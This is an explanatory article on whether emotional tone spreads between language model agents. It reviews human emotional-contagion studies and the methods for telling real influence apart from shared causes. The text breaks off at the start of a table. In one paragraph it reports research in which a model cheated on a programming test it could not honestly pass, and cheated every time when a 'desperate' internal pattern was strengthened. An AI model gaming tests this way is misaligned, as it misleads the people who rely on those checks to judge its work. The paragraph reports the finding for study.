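# How Emotional Tone Spreads Between Language Model Agents

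## Language model agents, emotional tone and what it means for tone to spread

Language model agents are programs that use a language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, to read messages and produce the next message or action. Companies and researchers now connect several agents, so that much of what one agent reads is text that another wrote. That text may have a calm, warm, anxious or hostile tone. Tone spreads when the tone of one agent's text causes another agent to write in a more similar tone, which resembles emotional contagion between people.

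Suppose one agent monitors a company's database while another prepares a software release. The database agent writes, "The backup has failed AGAIN. We could lose every customer record. Stop the release now!" The release agent answers, "This is terrifying. I'm stopping everything before we lose the lot!"

The two messages alone don't show whether the warning caused the alarm in the answer. The release agent may have received the same error report and might have sounded just as alarmed without the warning, or it may write that way about every failed backup. Even if the warning did cause the alarm, the agent may have been reacting to the news in it rather than the capital letters. To isolate the effect of tone, an experimenter would run the release agent many times from the same starting point, half the time with the alarmed warning and half the time with a flat one that states the same facts,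 and compare the answers.

*How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) reports a related comparison in a simulated crowd. Agents standing in a long line received written descriptions of their neighbours' faces, gestures, voices and movements, and four agents at one end started in panic. The others registered as panicked in 60% of their updates, but in only 9% when Durupinar hid all the neighbours' cues. Something therefore passed from agent to agent, but it is less clear whether it was mood. Hiding a scream also hides a warning, and in their logged reasoning the agents treated some gestures, such as shielding, as evidence of a nearby threat.

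### From one agent's output to another's input

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next in a document. It continues a given text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It reads messages or the results of tools such as a web search, writes a message or takes an action, and then reads the reply or result. The model that drives an agent is called its backend model, and two agents with different names and jobs may well have the same one.

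What a model learned in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that define it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls this parametric memory. Any other information the model uses has to be in its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to while it writes, including its own answer. The largest context windows of the Claude models hold a million tokens. A message from another agent does not change the model's weights and affects the model only by being in its context window.

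Emotional tone can stay in an agent's context for a long time. Each answer in a conversation becomes part of the input for the next, and earlier turns remain in full until the context window fills up or a program condenses them. An alarmed warning and the agent's own alarmed reply therefore remain part of the input to every later answer. But Claude's interface drops the model's private reasoning from earlier turns (except while a tool call is still under way), so anxious reasoning mostly disappears if it didn't affect the message.

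Agent memory usually means text that a program saves and puts into a later prompt. Each of Durupinar's agents keeps notes on the last six notable events, which cover about 15 to 20 seconds of simulated time. The program adds these notes to the next prompt, along with the agent's personality, goal, current mood scores and a description of what it sees and hears. Because the model writes the notes itself, an alarmed interpretation of events can reappear in the prompt a few seconds later as if it were a record of what happened.

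Software carries messages between agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an experimental feature in which several agents work as a team, each with its own context window. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that each agent has a mailbox file. The sender's message goes into the file, and the software delivers it from there to the recipient with its tone intact. The channel is narrower in Durupinar's crowd, where a fixed template reports how many neighbours look fearful or are screaming, with more detail on the three nearest. Each agent therefore receives a description of tone rather than the tone itself.

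It also matters who can read whom. Three arrangements recur:

- A pair, which suits the study of direct reactions. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) a buyer agent and a seller agent haggle over consumer products, each under a prompt that assigns it an emotion.
- A group that shares one transcript, which suits joint discussion. In one set-up of *COOP²* (2026), a study of cooperation, the agents speak in order and each sees every earlier message.
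- A network in which each agent sees only its neighbours, which suits the study of spread over a distance. The agents in *AgentsNet* (2025), a test of coordination, work in rounds and exchange messages only with those next to them.

Engineers draw all of these as diagrams of dots and arrows. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an arrow means that one agent can receive another's messages, though not necessarily the reverse. The arrangement of arrows limits how fast tone can spread. In a shared transcript, every agent sees an alarmed message at the next turn. In a line of five agents who hear only from their neighbours, alarm takes at least four rounds to get from one end to the other, and the three agents in between reword it on the way. *COOP²* also tests a leader who broadcasts to all the others, so one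 agent's tone affects what the whole group reads. Larger systems use a wider range of structures, and *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists layered, centralized and decentralized ones as well as the shared pool of messages.

### Sentiment, tone, persona and stance

Sentiment, the coarsest measure of a text's mood, is negative, neutral or positive. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with emotion recognition, which names the emotion or places it on a scale. A customer who is furious about a delay and one who is sad about it both write with negative sentiment. Tone is broader and includes sentiment, intensity, warmth and hostility.

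Much of the finer measurement of tone uses two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to activated. The easiest way to score a text is to look up its words in a list that gives each word a score. *PoKi* (2020), a study of poems by children, used a list of about 20,000 English words scored from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores of the words in each poem. "Nice" has a valence of 0.93 and an arousal of 0.44, while "despair" has 0.11 and 0.79. Averaging ignores context, so the word "despair" lowers the valence score of "nobody need despair".

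Durupinar instead has the language model score valence and arousal from −1 to 1, and counts an agent as panicked when its valence is below 0 and its arousal is above 0.35. Rescaled to the same range, "despair" would have a valence of −0.78 and an arousal of 0.58, well within those limits. Anger also falls within them, so Durupinar had to go back to the faces, shouts and screams to tell an angry crowd from a frightened one.

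A message can also be negative without being hostile. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of the agent-only social network Moltbook, separates negative content from conflict, a label it uses only for open antagonism towards another agent. The database agent's warning is very negative but contains no attack on anyone.

A persona is the character an agent is told to play or shows by default. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, compare the model to a novelist and the helpful assistant to a character in the novel. Developers train that default character, and a prompt can add another on top of it. Durupinar does this by including scores for five personality traits in the prompt. An agent with a nervous persona may write in an alarmed tone whatever its neighbours do.

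Finally, stance is the position an agent takes on a question, as distinct from the tone in which it states that position. Two more agents might join the discussion of the release. One writes, "Thank you all, this has been lovely work. May I gently suggest that we delete the product and never release anything again?" The other writes, "Only a fool ships without a backup. Wait an hour, run it again, then release." The scores below are rough judgements meant to show how the measures work.

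| | Alarmed warning | Polite suggestion | Rude instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | negative | positive | negative |
| Tone | anxious and urgent | warm and mild | contemptuous |
| Valence (−1 to 1) | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Arousal (−1 to 1) | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Persona on show | nervous watchman | courteous colleague | impatient boss |
| Stance on the release | stop it now | abandon it for good | delay it by an hour |

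A program that measured only sentiment would pick out the polite suggestion as the pleasant one, even though it proposes by far the most drastic action of the three and the rude instruction proposes the most moderate.

Sentiment and stance can also differ in people's writing. For *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) had annotators label more than 4,000 tweets on five topics for both. Guessing stance from the annotators' sentiment labels, using the best rule for each topic, scored 53 on an accuracy measure that runs to 100. Always guessing the most common stance scored 40, and a simple program that used sequences of words and letters scored 58. Sentiment therefore helps predict stance but is a poor substitute for it.

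The mismatch between sentiment and stance occurs in both directions. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) gives the example of a tweet that opposes legal abortion in positive language. In the two collections of tweets used in *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (2019), more than half of the tweets that supported their topic were negative in sentiment. Agents in a gloomy exchange may likewise agree with each other.

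### Four things that can spread

"Spread" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The simplest kind of spread is copying style. The release agent picks up the database agent's exclamation marks and talk of terror, and perhaps nothing else about it changes. This is the kind of spread that comparing sentiment labels can detect. In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) label almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments on Moltbook and compare the sentiment of each reply with that of the text it answers. They treat the labels as measurements of text, and the link between a text and its reply as an association that may not be causal.

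A change in an agent's reported or internal state goes further. In Durupinar's crowd the state is a pair of stored numbers. At each update the model returns a target for valence and for arousal, and the program moves the stored number halfway towards it:

new value = 0.5 × old value + 0.5 × target

An agent at valence 0 with a target of −0.8 moves to −0.4, and if the target stays the same, to −0.6 at the next update. The number then goes into the agent's next prompt, so alarm can outlast the message that caused it. Durupinar calls this state internal because other agents cannot see it, but it is a number that the model reads and rewrites.

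Sofroniew and colleagues looked for emotion in the internal network activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters with one of 171 emotions, then used its activity on those stories to derive a pattern for each emotion that they could later measure or strengthen. The patterns tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the current passage. The researchers found no sign of a lasting mood in the network's activity, although the model can recover an emotion from earlier text.

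Stance can also change, as when an agent that recommended shipping the software now recommends waiting. A good argument in emotionally neutral prose can cause this change, and the agent may sound as cheerful as it did before.

The change that matters most in practice is in what an agent does, such as when the release agent stops the release. An agent's wording can be a misleading guide to its actions. Sofroniew and colleagues gave a model a programming task with a speed test that no honest solution could pass. Without intervention, the model cheated in 30% of attempts. When the researchers slightly strengthened the pattern for "desperate", it cheated every time, and when they weakened the pattern, it never did. Yet the transcript they show of a desperate run contains no clear sign of desperation. This isn't an example of spread, because the researchers changed the pattern themselves rather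 than through another agent's message. But it does mean that an agent could act differently without sounding different, and researchers who scored only the wording would miss the change. It is just as easy to imagine an agent that writes in terror but still ships the software.

In the four cases, researchers measure words, scores, network activity and actions, all of which they can observe. None of these establishes whether an agent feels anything, and the researchers do not assume that it does. *Deal Me Maybe* treats emotion as a setting that the experimenter controls. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" and stress that these do not imply subjective experience. An "alarmed agent" is therefore an agent whose text or measured state shows signs of alarm.

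If tone spreads, agents that are supposed to check one another's work may take on the same unfounded alarm or confidence and make the same error. Exchanges may also escalate, with each response more hostile or forceful than the one before. A large population of agents may polarize into camps that differ in opinion or dislike each other.

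## Emotional contagion between people

Emotional contagion is the tendency of one person's expressed emotion to make another person's emotion more like it. Psychologists have found signs of it among nurses, accountants, professional cricketers and Facebook users, and few doubt that it happens. They disagree more about how it works. One of the two main explanations requires a face and a body, so it cannot apply directly to a language model. In the other, emotion is a kind of information, which written text can carry.

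### Mimicry and social appraisal

The psychologists Elaine Hatfield, John Cacioppo and Richard Rapson set out the best-known account of emotional contagion in the early 1990s. In their view, people continuously copy the faces, postures and voices around them, mostly without noticing. Signals from their own muscles and glands then produce the feeling that goes with the copied expression, so returning a smile makes a person slightly happier. *The Ripple Effect* (Barsade, 2002) reviews the evidence for both steps. Babies a few days old mimic other people's expressions, and adults who adopt an expression or posture tend to report the matching emotion. Attention limits the process because people can't copy a face they aren't looking at.

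In social appraisal theory, people treat another person's emotion as evidence about the situation. An appraisal is a judgement of what an event means, such as whether it is dangerous. *Inter-City Emotional Synchrony Is Conditional on Mobility Patterns* describes the theory as the idea that people's view of an event depends on how others view it. For example, a colleague's frightened face suggests danger. Barsade describes a related idea, social comparison, in which people check the moods around them to find out how they should feel.

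The two accounts often predict the same thing. Suppose a plane shudders, a woman gasps and grips her armrest, and the man in the next seat becomes afraid. He may have caught the fear from her face, or he may have concluded from her reaction that the plane is in trouble.

Now suppose he doesn't trust her judgement, because she has gasped at every bump since take-off. If fear spreads by mimicry, he should still catch some of hers for as long as he watches her. If he uses her fear as information, he should mostly ignore it. A distrusted person's emotion can even have the opposite effect, as when a card player is dismayed to see an opponent look delighted.

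Or suppose he trusts her but thinks she is afraid of a wasp on her sleeve. Mimicry would still make him somewhat afraid. Social appraisal might make him wary of the wasp, but would leave him calm about the plane.

The wasp case is the better test. Both accounts can explain why a distrusted person's mood spreads poorly, since people may look less at someone they distrust and therefore mimic them less. The wasp changes what the fear means without giving the man a reason to look away. But the accounts don't exclude each other, and he could easily mimic the fear and interpret it at the same time.

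### An actor in the meeting

Before Barsade's experiment, field studies had found that teammates' moods rise and fall together, but this did not show that one person's mood changes another's. To test that, Barsade put an actor into groups of business students. There were 94 students in 29 groups, and each group acted as a committee dividing a pot of bonus money. Every member argued for one employee, and if the committee failed to agree within 30 minutes, nobody got a bonus.

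The actor was a drama student whom Barsade had trained to play four moods: cheerful enthusiasm, serene warmth, hostile irritability and depressed sluggishness. He always spoke first and gave the same opening speech word for word, changing only his facial expression, voice and posture. This is much like sending the release agent the same facts in two tones, except that the actor's tone did not come from his choice of words.

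Students rated their own mood before and after on a nine-point scale. On average, their mood rose by 0.41 points with the pleasant actor and fell by 0.26 with the unpleasant one. Four trained coders, who did not know the purpose of the experiment, also rated the students' mood from video that did not show the actor. The coders' average rating of pleasant mood was 2.75 out of 5 with the pleasant actor and 2.33 with the unpleasant one. That gap is about 0.8 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differ), which psychologists usually consider large.

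The evidence that the caught mood changed behaviour is weaker. Groups whose mood improved more had less conflict, and groups that the coders rated as more cheerful divided the money more evenly. But these are correlations across 26 groups, and a meeting that was going well could just as easily have caused the good mood. The actor's pleasantness, which Barsade did assign at random, had almost no correlation with how cooperative individual students rated themselves (0.09) or one another (−0.06).

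Barsade's experiment also can't separate mimicry from appraisal. The students may have mirrored the actor's smile, or taken it as a sign that the meeting was going well. It is also more pleasant to spend half an hour with a cheerful person, which could have improved their mood without any contagion.

### The Facebook experiment

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, studied contagion through Facebook posts rather than in-person meetings. For one week in January 2012, they altered the News Feed, where Facebook shows users their friends' posts, for 689,003 people. Some users saw fewer posts with positive words, and others fewer with negative words. Each targeted post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out of the feed on a given viewing, but it stayed visible on the friend's own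 page. Control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random.

The researchers then measured the percentage of positive and negative words in the users' own writing. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to the control group. The figure in brackets is Cohen's d, the difference measured in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

| Posts removed from the feed | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
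|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 (0.02) | +0.04 (0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 (0.008) | −0.07 (0.02) |

All four changes are in the direction that contagion would produce, but they are tiny. The largest is a drop of one positive word per thousand. Users wrote a little under 200 words each that week, so this amounts to about one fewer positive word for every five people. The removals had a more noticeable effect on how much people wrote. Users who had positive posts removed from their feeds wrote 3.3% fewer words. Kramer and colleagues anticipated the objection that the emotional effects were too small to matter. They argued that the intervention was slight, that daily life affects people's moods far more than Facebook does, and that even the smallest of these effects would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across the whole site.

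The measure was also crude. The software, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, relies on word lists and so misses negation. John Grohol criticized this flaw on the website Psych Central and argued that the researchers had not measured emotions at all. Random errors like missed negations would probably hide a real effect more often than create one. The objection about emotions is harder to answer, because a user who writes fewer cheerful words may feel the same as before.

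Kramer and colleagues had evidence that users were not simply copying words. Users who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words, though they had no additional positive words to copy. But removing a friend's happy post also removed the friend's happy news, so the experiment could not separate tone from content, whereas Barsade did so by using identical speeches.

The experiment is best known for the dispute over consent. Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked, had decided that its programme for protecting human research subjects did not cover the project, because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. After the paper came out, the journal's editor-in-chief wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014)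 that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on consent. Verma still called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out.

### Rain in another city

Researchers who can't alter anyone's feed need something that changes one person's mood without directly affecting their friend's. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) used rain. If people in dry Phoenix write gloomier posts when it rains on their friends in Seattle, the weather in Phoenix can't be the reason.

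The team, which included Kramer, took the posts of English-speaking Facebook users in the 100 largest US cities over 1,180 days and scored them with the same word-counting software. Their model for each city and day was roughly this:

mood in the city = day effect + city effect + β × local rain + γ × friends' mood + error

The day effect covers things like holidays, and the city effect covers lasting differences between places. γ measures the influence of friends. A plain correlation would give the wrong value for γ because friends influence each other in both directions. Coviello and colleagues therefore used a method economists call instrumental variables. They first estimated how much rain in the friends' cities changed the friends' posts, then put only that predicted change into the model in place of the friends' actual mood. For the main estimates, they kept only days when the city itself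 was dry.

A rainy day reduced positive posts by 1.19% and increased negative ones by 1.16%. Each additional positive or negative post then led the author's friends in other cities to write between one and two more of the same kind. By this estimate, a rainy day in New York produces about 1,500 extra negative posts there and 700 elsewhere.

These numbers are larger than the tiny effects in the Facebook experiment, but the two measure different things. Coviello and colleagues estimated one person's total effect on all their friends. If someone with 200 friends prompts two additional posts among them, that is a hundredth of a post per friend. Emotional contagion online may therefore be almost undetectable in any one reader and still add up across a network.

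Two checks support the result. Tomorrow's rain had no effect on friends' posts today. The estimates also barely changed when the researchers controlled for how often people wrote about the weather, so friends were not just joining in a conversation about rain. The method still assumes that rain in Seattle affects people in Phoenix only through the mood of their Seattle friends. A storm that cancels a visit would disappoint the friend in Phoenix directly, though cancelled visits are unlikely to account for most of the effect.

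### What people read before they tweet

Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, relied on observation alone, without an intervention or a natural experiment such as rainfall. They selected 3,800 Twitter users at random and, for each tweet these users wrote during a week in September 2014, collected everything that the accounts they followed had posted in the hour before. A program scored each tweet as negative, neutral or positive. For comparison, the researchers pooled all these earlier tweets and sampled from them at random, which gave the mix a user would see if the tone of what users read had no link to the tone of what they wrote.

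In the hour before users wrote a negative tweet, 21.6% of the tweets they saw were negative, compared with 17.3% in the random mix. Before they wrote a positive tweet, 38.9% of the tweets they saw were positive, compared with 34.4% in the random mix. Before they wrote a neutral tweet, their feed was almost the same as the random mix.

The differences are clear, but contagion may not be the cause. Ferrara and Yang acknowledge that gloomy people may follow other gloomy people, which would produce the same pattern without contagion. Their random mix pools the feeds of all users, so it can't correct for this. They also had to make the unrealistic assumption that users read everything posted in the previous hour. The study is mainly useful for measuring how closely the emotional tone of what people read matches that of what they write on an ordinary day. Coviello and colleagues provide much better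 evidence of influence.

Later writers treat emotional contagion as established. *Emotions and Digital Well-Being* cites the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross, who define digital emotion contagion as a reader's emotion becoming more like the poster's. A more recent study of posts after celebrity suicides, *Online propagation of emotions*, cites research that extends contagion to emails, web pages and emojis. However, the large online studies all measured words rather than the emotions in Goldenberg and Gross's definition.

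### Do bad moods spread more than good ones?

There are good reasons to expect unpleasant moods to spread more easily than pleasant ones. People react faster and more strongly to bad events than to good ones, and they give negative information more weight, which psychologists call negativity bias. Barsade cites Bartel and Saavedra's study of 70 work groups, in which members' moods were more likely to converge when the moods were unpleasant.

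In Barsade's own experiment, though, unpleasant moods spread no more than pleasant ones. Barsade suggests that the students found the actor's hostility out of place and paid him less attention, and that a depressed person is easy to overlook. More energetic moods did not spread more either. Kramer and colleagues likewise found no difference between the effects of positive and negative posts, despite their very large sample. They took this as a sign that users were responding to their friends' emotions rather than their news, since bad news should have had a stronger effect.

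Coviello and colleagues found that positive emotion spread more than negative emotion. Each additional positive post led to 1.75 more positive posts among friends, and each additional negative post led to 1.29 more negative ones. Ferrara and Yang also concluded that people adopt positive emotions more readily, but the base rates make this doubtful. Their users normally saw twice as many positive tweets as negative ones. Compared with this baseline, negative tweets were 25% more common in what users saw before posting a negative tweet, while positive tweets were only 13% more common before a positive one. By this measure, the negative link looks stronger.

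*Social Bots' Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies* reports that emotional content spreads faster than unemotional content, but that there is no consensus on whether people share positive or negative content more. People seem to notice bad moods more than good ones, but they don't necessarily catch them more, perhaps because they can also turn away from someone unpleasant or respond to misery with kindness.

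### Moral outrage and the share button

People can share an emotional message without feeling the emotion it expresses. Someone who shares a furious post may be furious too, or amused, or hoping to look like a good member of the group. Research on "moral contagion" is about how messages are shared, so it bears on which tones a network amplifies and only indirectly on what its members feel.

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words, such as "hate", that appear in both a list of moral words and a list of emotional words. Each additional such word was associated with 19% more retweets for gun control, 17% for same-sex marriage and 24% for climate change. Words that were only moral or only emotional had smaller and less consistent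 effects.

Sharing also depended on which emotion a tweet expressed, and the pattern differed by topic. Negative moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing of tweets about climate change and less sharing of tweets about same-sex marriage, where the mood at the time was mostly celebratory. Sadness was associated with less sharing on all three topics. For gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words also increased sharing more among people on the tweet author's political side than among opponents.

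Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results from the original data and then tried the method on six other sets of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of them, and in only one after the researchers controlled for factors such as the author's number of followers. For comparison, they tested a deliberately meaningless predictor, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z occur in a tweet. A higher letter count predicted more sharing in four of the six sets, and the letter count did better than moral-emotional words alone in five.

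Burton and colleagues argue that almost anything can correlate with sharing in a very large collection of social media posts, so a significant correlation is weak evidence that the words themselves cause people to share. For example, the letter Z can correlate with sharing without causing it. One possible reason is that longer tweets contain more of every letter, and length may go with other qualities that people like to share.

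The correlation has held up fairly well since. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the original analysis in a preregistered study of 849,266 new messages and found 15% more sharing per word. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and estimated the increase at 12%, with an uncertainty range of 6% to 19%. The association is therefore probably real but smaller than it first appeared. Burton and colleagues' objection still applies, because the same hidden cause may produce the correlation in each dataset.

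The estimated size of such an effect also depends heavily on how researchers detect moral language. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), a work-in-progress note, used a small language model to code all nine of the earlier sets of tweets. It looked at moral wording in general, which is not quite what Brady and colleagues counted, and found that such wording went with more sharing in seven of the nine sets. For gun control, a word list had given a ratio of 0.98, or practically no effect, while the language model gave 3.73, or almost four times as much sharing.

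### What could carry over to text-only agents

Part of Hatfield, Cacioppo and Rapson's account cannot apply to an agent that reads and writes only text. Such an agent has no face to copy a frown with, and no muscles or glands to provide bodily feedback. It can copy alarmed wording and then reread what it wrote, which is a kind of feedback loop, but the research on smiles and posture is not evidence that this loop works in the same way.

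Research on people suggests that emotions spread more through nonverbal cues than through words. Hatfield and colleagues reported that a person's words strongly influence how others judge that person's feelings, but that the others' own feelings depend more on nonverbal cues. In Barsade's experiment, changes in a speaker's voice, face and posture altered other people's moods even though the prepared words stayed the same.

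People nevertheless appear to catch some emotion from text alone, since Facebook users could neither see nor hear the friends whose posts they read. That makes contagion between agents more plausible, but it shows only that emotion can spread without the reader seeing the sender's face. The readers still had bodies, and someone reading a miserable post may wince or imagine the friend's voice.

Social appraisal needs much less, because an agent only has to treat the emotion in a message as evidence about the world, as the agents in Durupinar's simulated crowd did with some gestures. But the strength of the effect could be very different in agents than in people. Work, family and sleep also affect a Facebook user's mood, while an agent has only its context, and one alarmed message may be a large part of that.

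The examples of the wasp and the nervous flyer also suggest a way to tell the two processes apart in agents. An experimenter could send the release agent the same alarmed warning about the failed backup, but add that the database agent sends one like it every morning, or that its alarm is about a different database. An agent that uses emotion as information should then become calmer. If it keeps writing in capital letters, it is probably copying.

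## Telling influence apart from shared causes

Two agents may write in the same tone because one influenced the other, or because both had the same reason to write that way. On the social network Moltbook, comments are more often hostile under hostile posts. *MoltNet* treats this as contagion but does not compare posts on the same topic. A post about a divisive subject can attract comments that would have been just as hostile if the post had been polite, so matching tone alone is weak evidence of contagion.

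### Five rival explanations

Besides influence, the most obvious explanation for an agent's tone is the topic. Most messages about a failed backup sound worried, so an agent that answers one will probably sound worried too, even if that particular message is calm.

A shared backend model can also make agents sound alike. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both agents ran on the same model, their debates tended to end in a style characteristic of that model. The style returned when they repeated some of the debates. The models also drifted apart in style when the agents discussed a topic without taking sides. Separate debates can't influence each other, so the resemblance between them must come from the model.

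Agents may share a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. This prompt often includes a persona, which can change how an agent responds to an event. Durupinar described the same alarmed crowd to a single agent with two different personas. The agent reported a valence of −0.20 with an emotionally stable persona and −0.60 with a nervous one. The gap disappeared when Durupinar left personality out of the prompt.

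An outside event can affect many agents at once. On 9 February 2026, agents flooded Moltbook with 356,389 posts in a fixed format for trading a digital token, 96% of everything posted that day. *MoltNet* reports complaints about such posts in 21 of the communities that received them and in 30 that received none. Someone unaware of the flood might conclude that irritation had spread from one community to the next.

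Finally, agents choose what to answer and which communities to join. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of posts in 42 Moltbook communities, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Newcomers' first posts scored 0.47 against the community they had joined and 0.34 against a randomly chosen one. Agents active for at least 10 of the 18 weeks did not grow more alike. Li and colleagues conclude that communities attract and keep agents that already fit in. This evidence is weaker for agents than it would be for people, who take time to adapt, because an agent that reads a forum before its first post has the forum's wording in its context and could imitate it immediately. Still, a gloomy forum could easily attract agents that are already gloomy and have no effect on their tone.

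### A worked example without any influence

Suppose a network of agents has only two topics, data breaches and houseplants, each with half of the threads. Of the messages about data breaches, 35% are negative. Of those about houseplants, 5% are. Every agent ignores the message it answers and writes in whatever tone is usual for the topic, so there is no contagion at all. Among 1,600 replies, the average counts would be:

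| Topic | Replies | Replies to a negative message | Negative replies to a negative message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data breaches | 800 | 280 | 98 |
| Houseplants | 800 | 40 | 2 |
| Total | 1,600 | 320 | 100 |

Only 20% of all messages are negative, yet 100 of the 320 replies to negative messages are negative, or 31%. In proportions, the calculation is:

(0.5 × 0.35² + 0.5 × 0.05²) / 0.20 = 0.3125

Each squared term is the chance that a message and its reply are both negative within that topic. Dividing by 0.20 restricts the calculation to negative messages. The 31% result exceeds the overall rate of 20% only because a negative message indicates that the thread is probably about data breaches, but a researcher could mistake the difference for contagion.

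A common check is to shuffle the replies among the messages at random and calculate the match again. If the researcher shuffles across all threads, replies about houseplants end up under messages about data breaches, and negative messages get negative replies only 20% of the time. The fall from 31% to 20% doesn't prove that agents respond to the messages they answer, because the shuffle also separates replies from their topics.

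If the researcher shuffles only within each topic, 35% of the replies to negative messages about data breaches are still negative, as are 5% of those about houseplants. The overall share stays at 31%, which correctly shows that it made no difference which message a reply was answering.

When Ben Chaabane and colleagues shuffled which replies went with which messages across all pairs on Moltbook, the share of negative replies to negative messages fell from 29.7% to 19.6%. Shuffling this way also mixes topics, so differences between topics could explain the whole fall, though the test doesn't show that they do.

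Real agents presumably don't ignore every message, but they may ignore many. *Form Without Function* (2026) used a program trained on human arguments to classify how Moltbook comments relate to what they answer, and found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of pairs. Half of all first comments arrived within a minute of the post. Neither finding shows that the agents ignored the posts, since a model can read and answer a post in seconds and a sympathetic comment need not contain an argument. Still, the posts may have had little influence on many of these comments.

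A within-topic shuffle needs topic labels that are neither too broad nor too narrow. If "data breaches" covers both stolen passwords and new security software, the same false match can reappear within that category. Very narrow categories can hide real contagion. If one furious message has made a whole thread furious, shuffling replies within that thread leaves the match in tone intact, so the test misses the message's influence.

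### When the shared cause is hidden

Researchers can shuffle within topics only if they know the topics. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, consider causes that nobody has recorded. In their example, Joey jumps off a bridge and so does his friend Ian. Joey might have inspired Ian to jump, or infected him with a parasite that suppresses the fear of falling. They might also have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they met in a thrill-seekers' club or through a love of roller coasters. Or they might both have jumped because the bridge was collapsing. Restraining Joey would help to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey's example or the parasite was the cause.

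In sociology, homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have recently been injured. Their injuries then affect their weight, which makes it look as if one friend has influenced the other.

The same can happen with agents. Suppose the owners of two agents have privately told them to watch for threats, and both agents therefore join a security forum. One posts an alarmed message on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Monday's message is a clue to the first agent's instructions. The shared forum is a clue that the second agent has similar instructions, which make it sound alarmed as well. Monday's tone therefore predicts Tuesday's even if the second agent never read the message. In a simple linear version of the argument, the apparent influence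 is the product of three correlations:

(first agent's instructions and its tone) × (the two agents' instructions) × (second agent's instructions and its tone)

If these are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7, the apparent influence is about 0.25, although the real influence is zero.

Controlling for the second agent's earlier tone doesn't solve the problem, because that tone is only a rough guide to its instructions. Shalizi and Thomas prove that, without strong assumptions, observational data cannot separate influence from hidden similarity. To separate the two, researchers have to record either the traits that affect behaviour or the traits that affect who connects with whom. They can rarely do this with people, but experimenters who build their own agents know every prompt and backend model. The Moltbook data that Li and colleagues used do not include the agents' system prompts.

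Shalizi and Thomas also simulated 400 people who tended to choose friends with a similar hidden trait but never influenced one another. The regression's estimate of a friend's effect should therefore have been above zero about as often as below it, but it was below zero in 4,010 of 5,000 simulations. They also found that a popular test based on one-sided friendships can suggest influence where there is none. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, so the test checks for a stronger statistical link in that direction. That pattern appeared in about 77% of the simulations.

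Real data can be just as misleading. In *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008) applied standard methods to surveys of several thousand teenagers and found that height appeared to be contagious. Each extra inch in a friend's height was associated with about an extra fifth of an inch in the teenager's own. A friend's acne seemed to raise the odds of acne by 62%, and a friend's headaches seemed to raise the odds of headaches by 47%, although neither estimate was statistically significant. All three estimates shrank when they adjusted for the teenagers' surroundings, and none was then statistically significant.

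If an experiment isn't possible, researchers can estimate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain their result. Clark (2026), in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, divides the observed ratio of risks by a factor that represents the assumed strength of hidden similarity. In the two-topic example, negative replies are 1.8 times as common after negative messages as after other messages (31% against 17%), so a hidden cause that raises the ratio by a factor of 1.8 would fully explain the difference. Clark applied the method to the US House of Representatives in 2008, when 58 members switched from no to yes on a bank rescue within four days. There was still apparent influence between connected members after assuming mild hidden similarity, but not after assuming moderate similarity.

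### Experiments that separate the causes

Experimenters can control far more about agents than about people. Five designs are especially useful:

| Design | What the experimenter does | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
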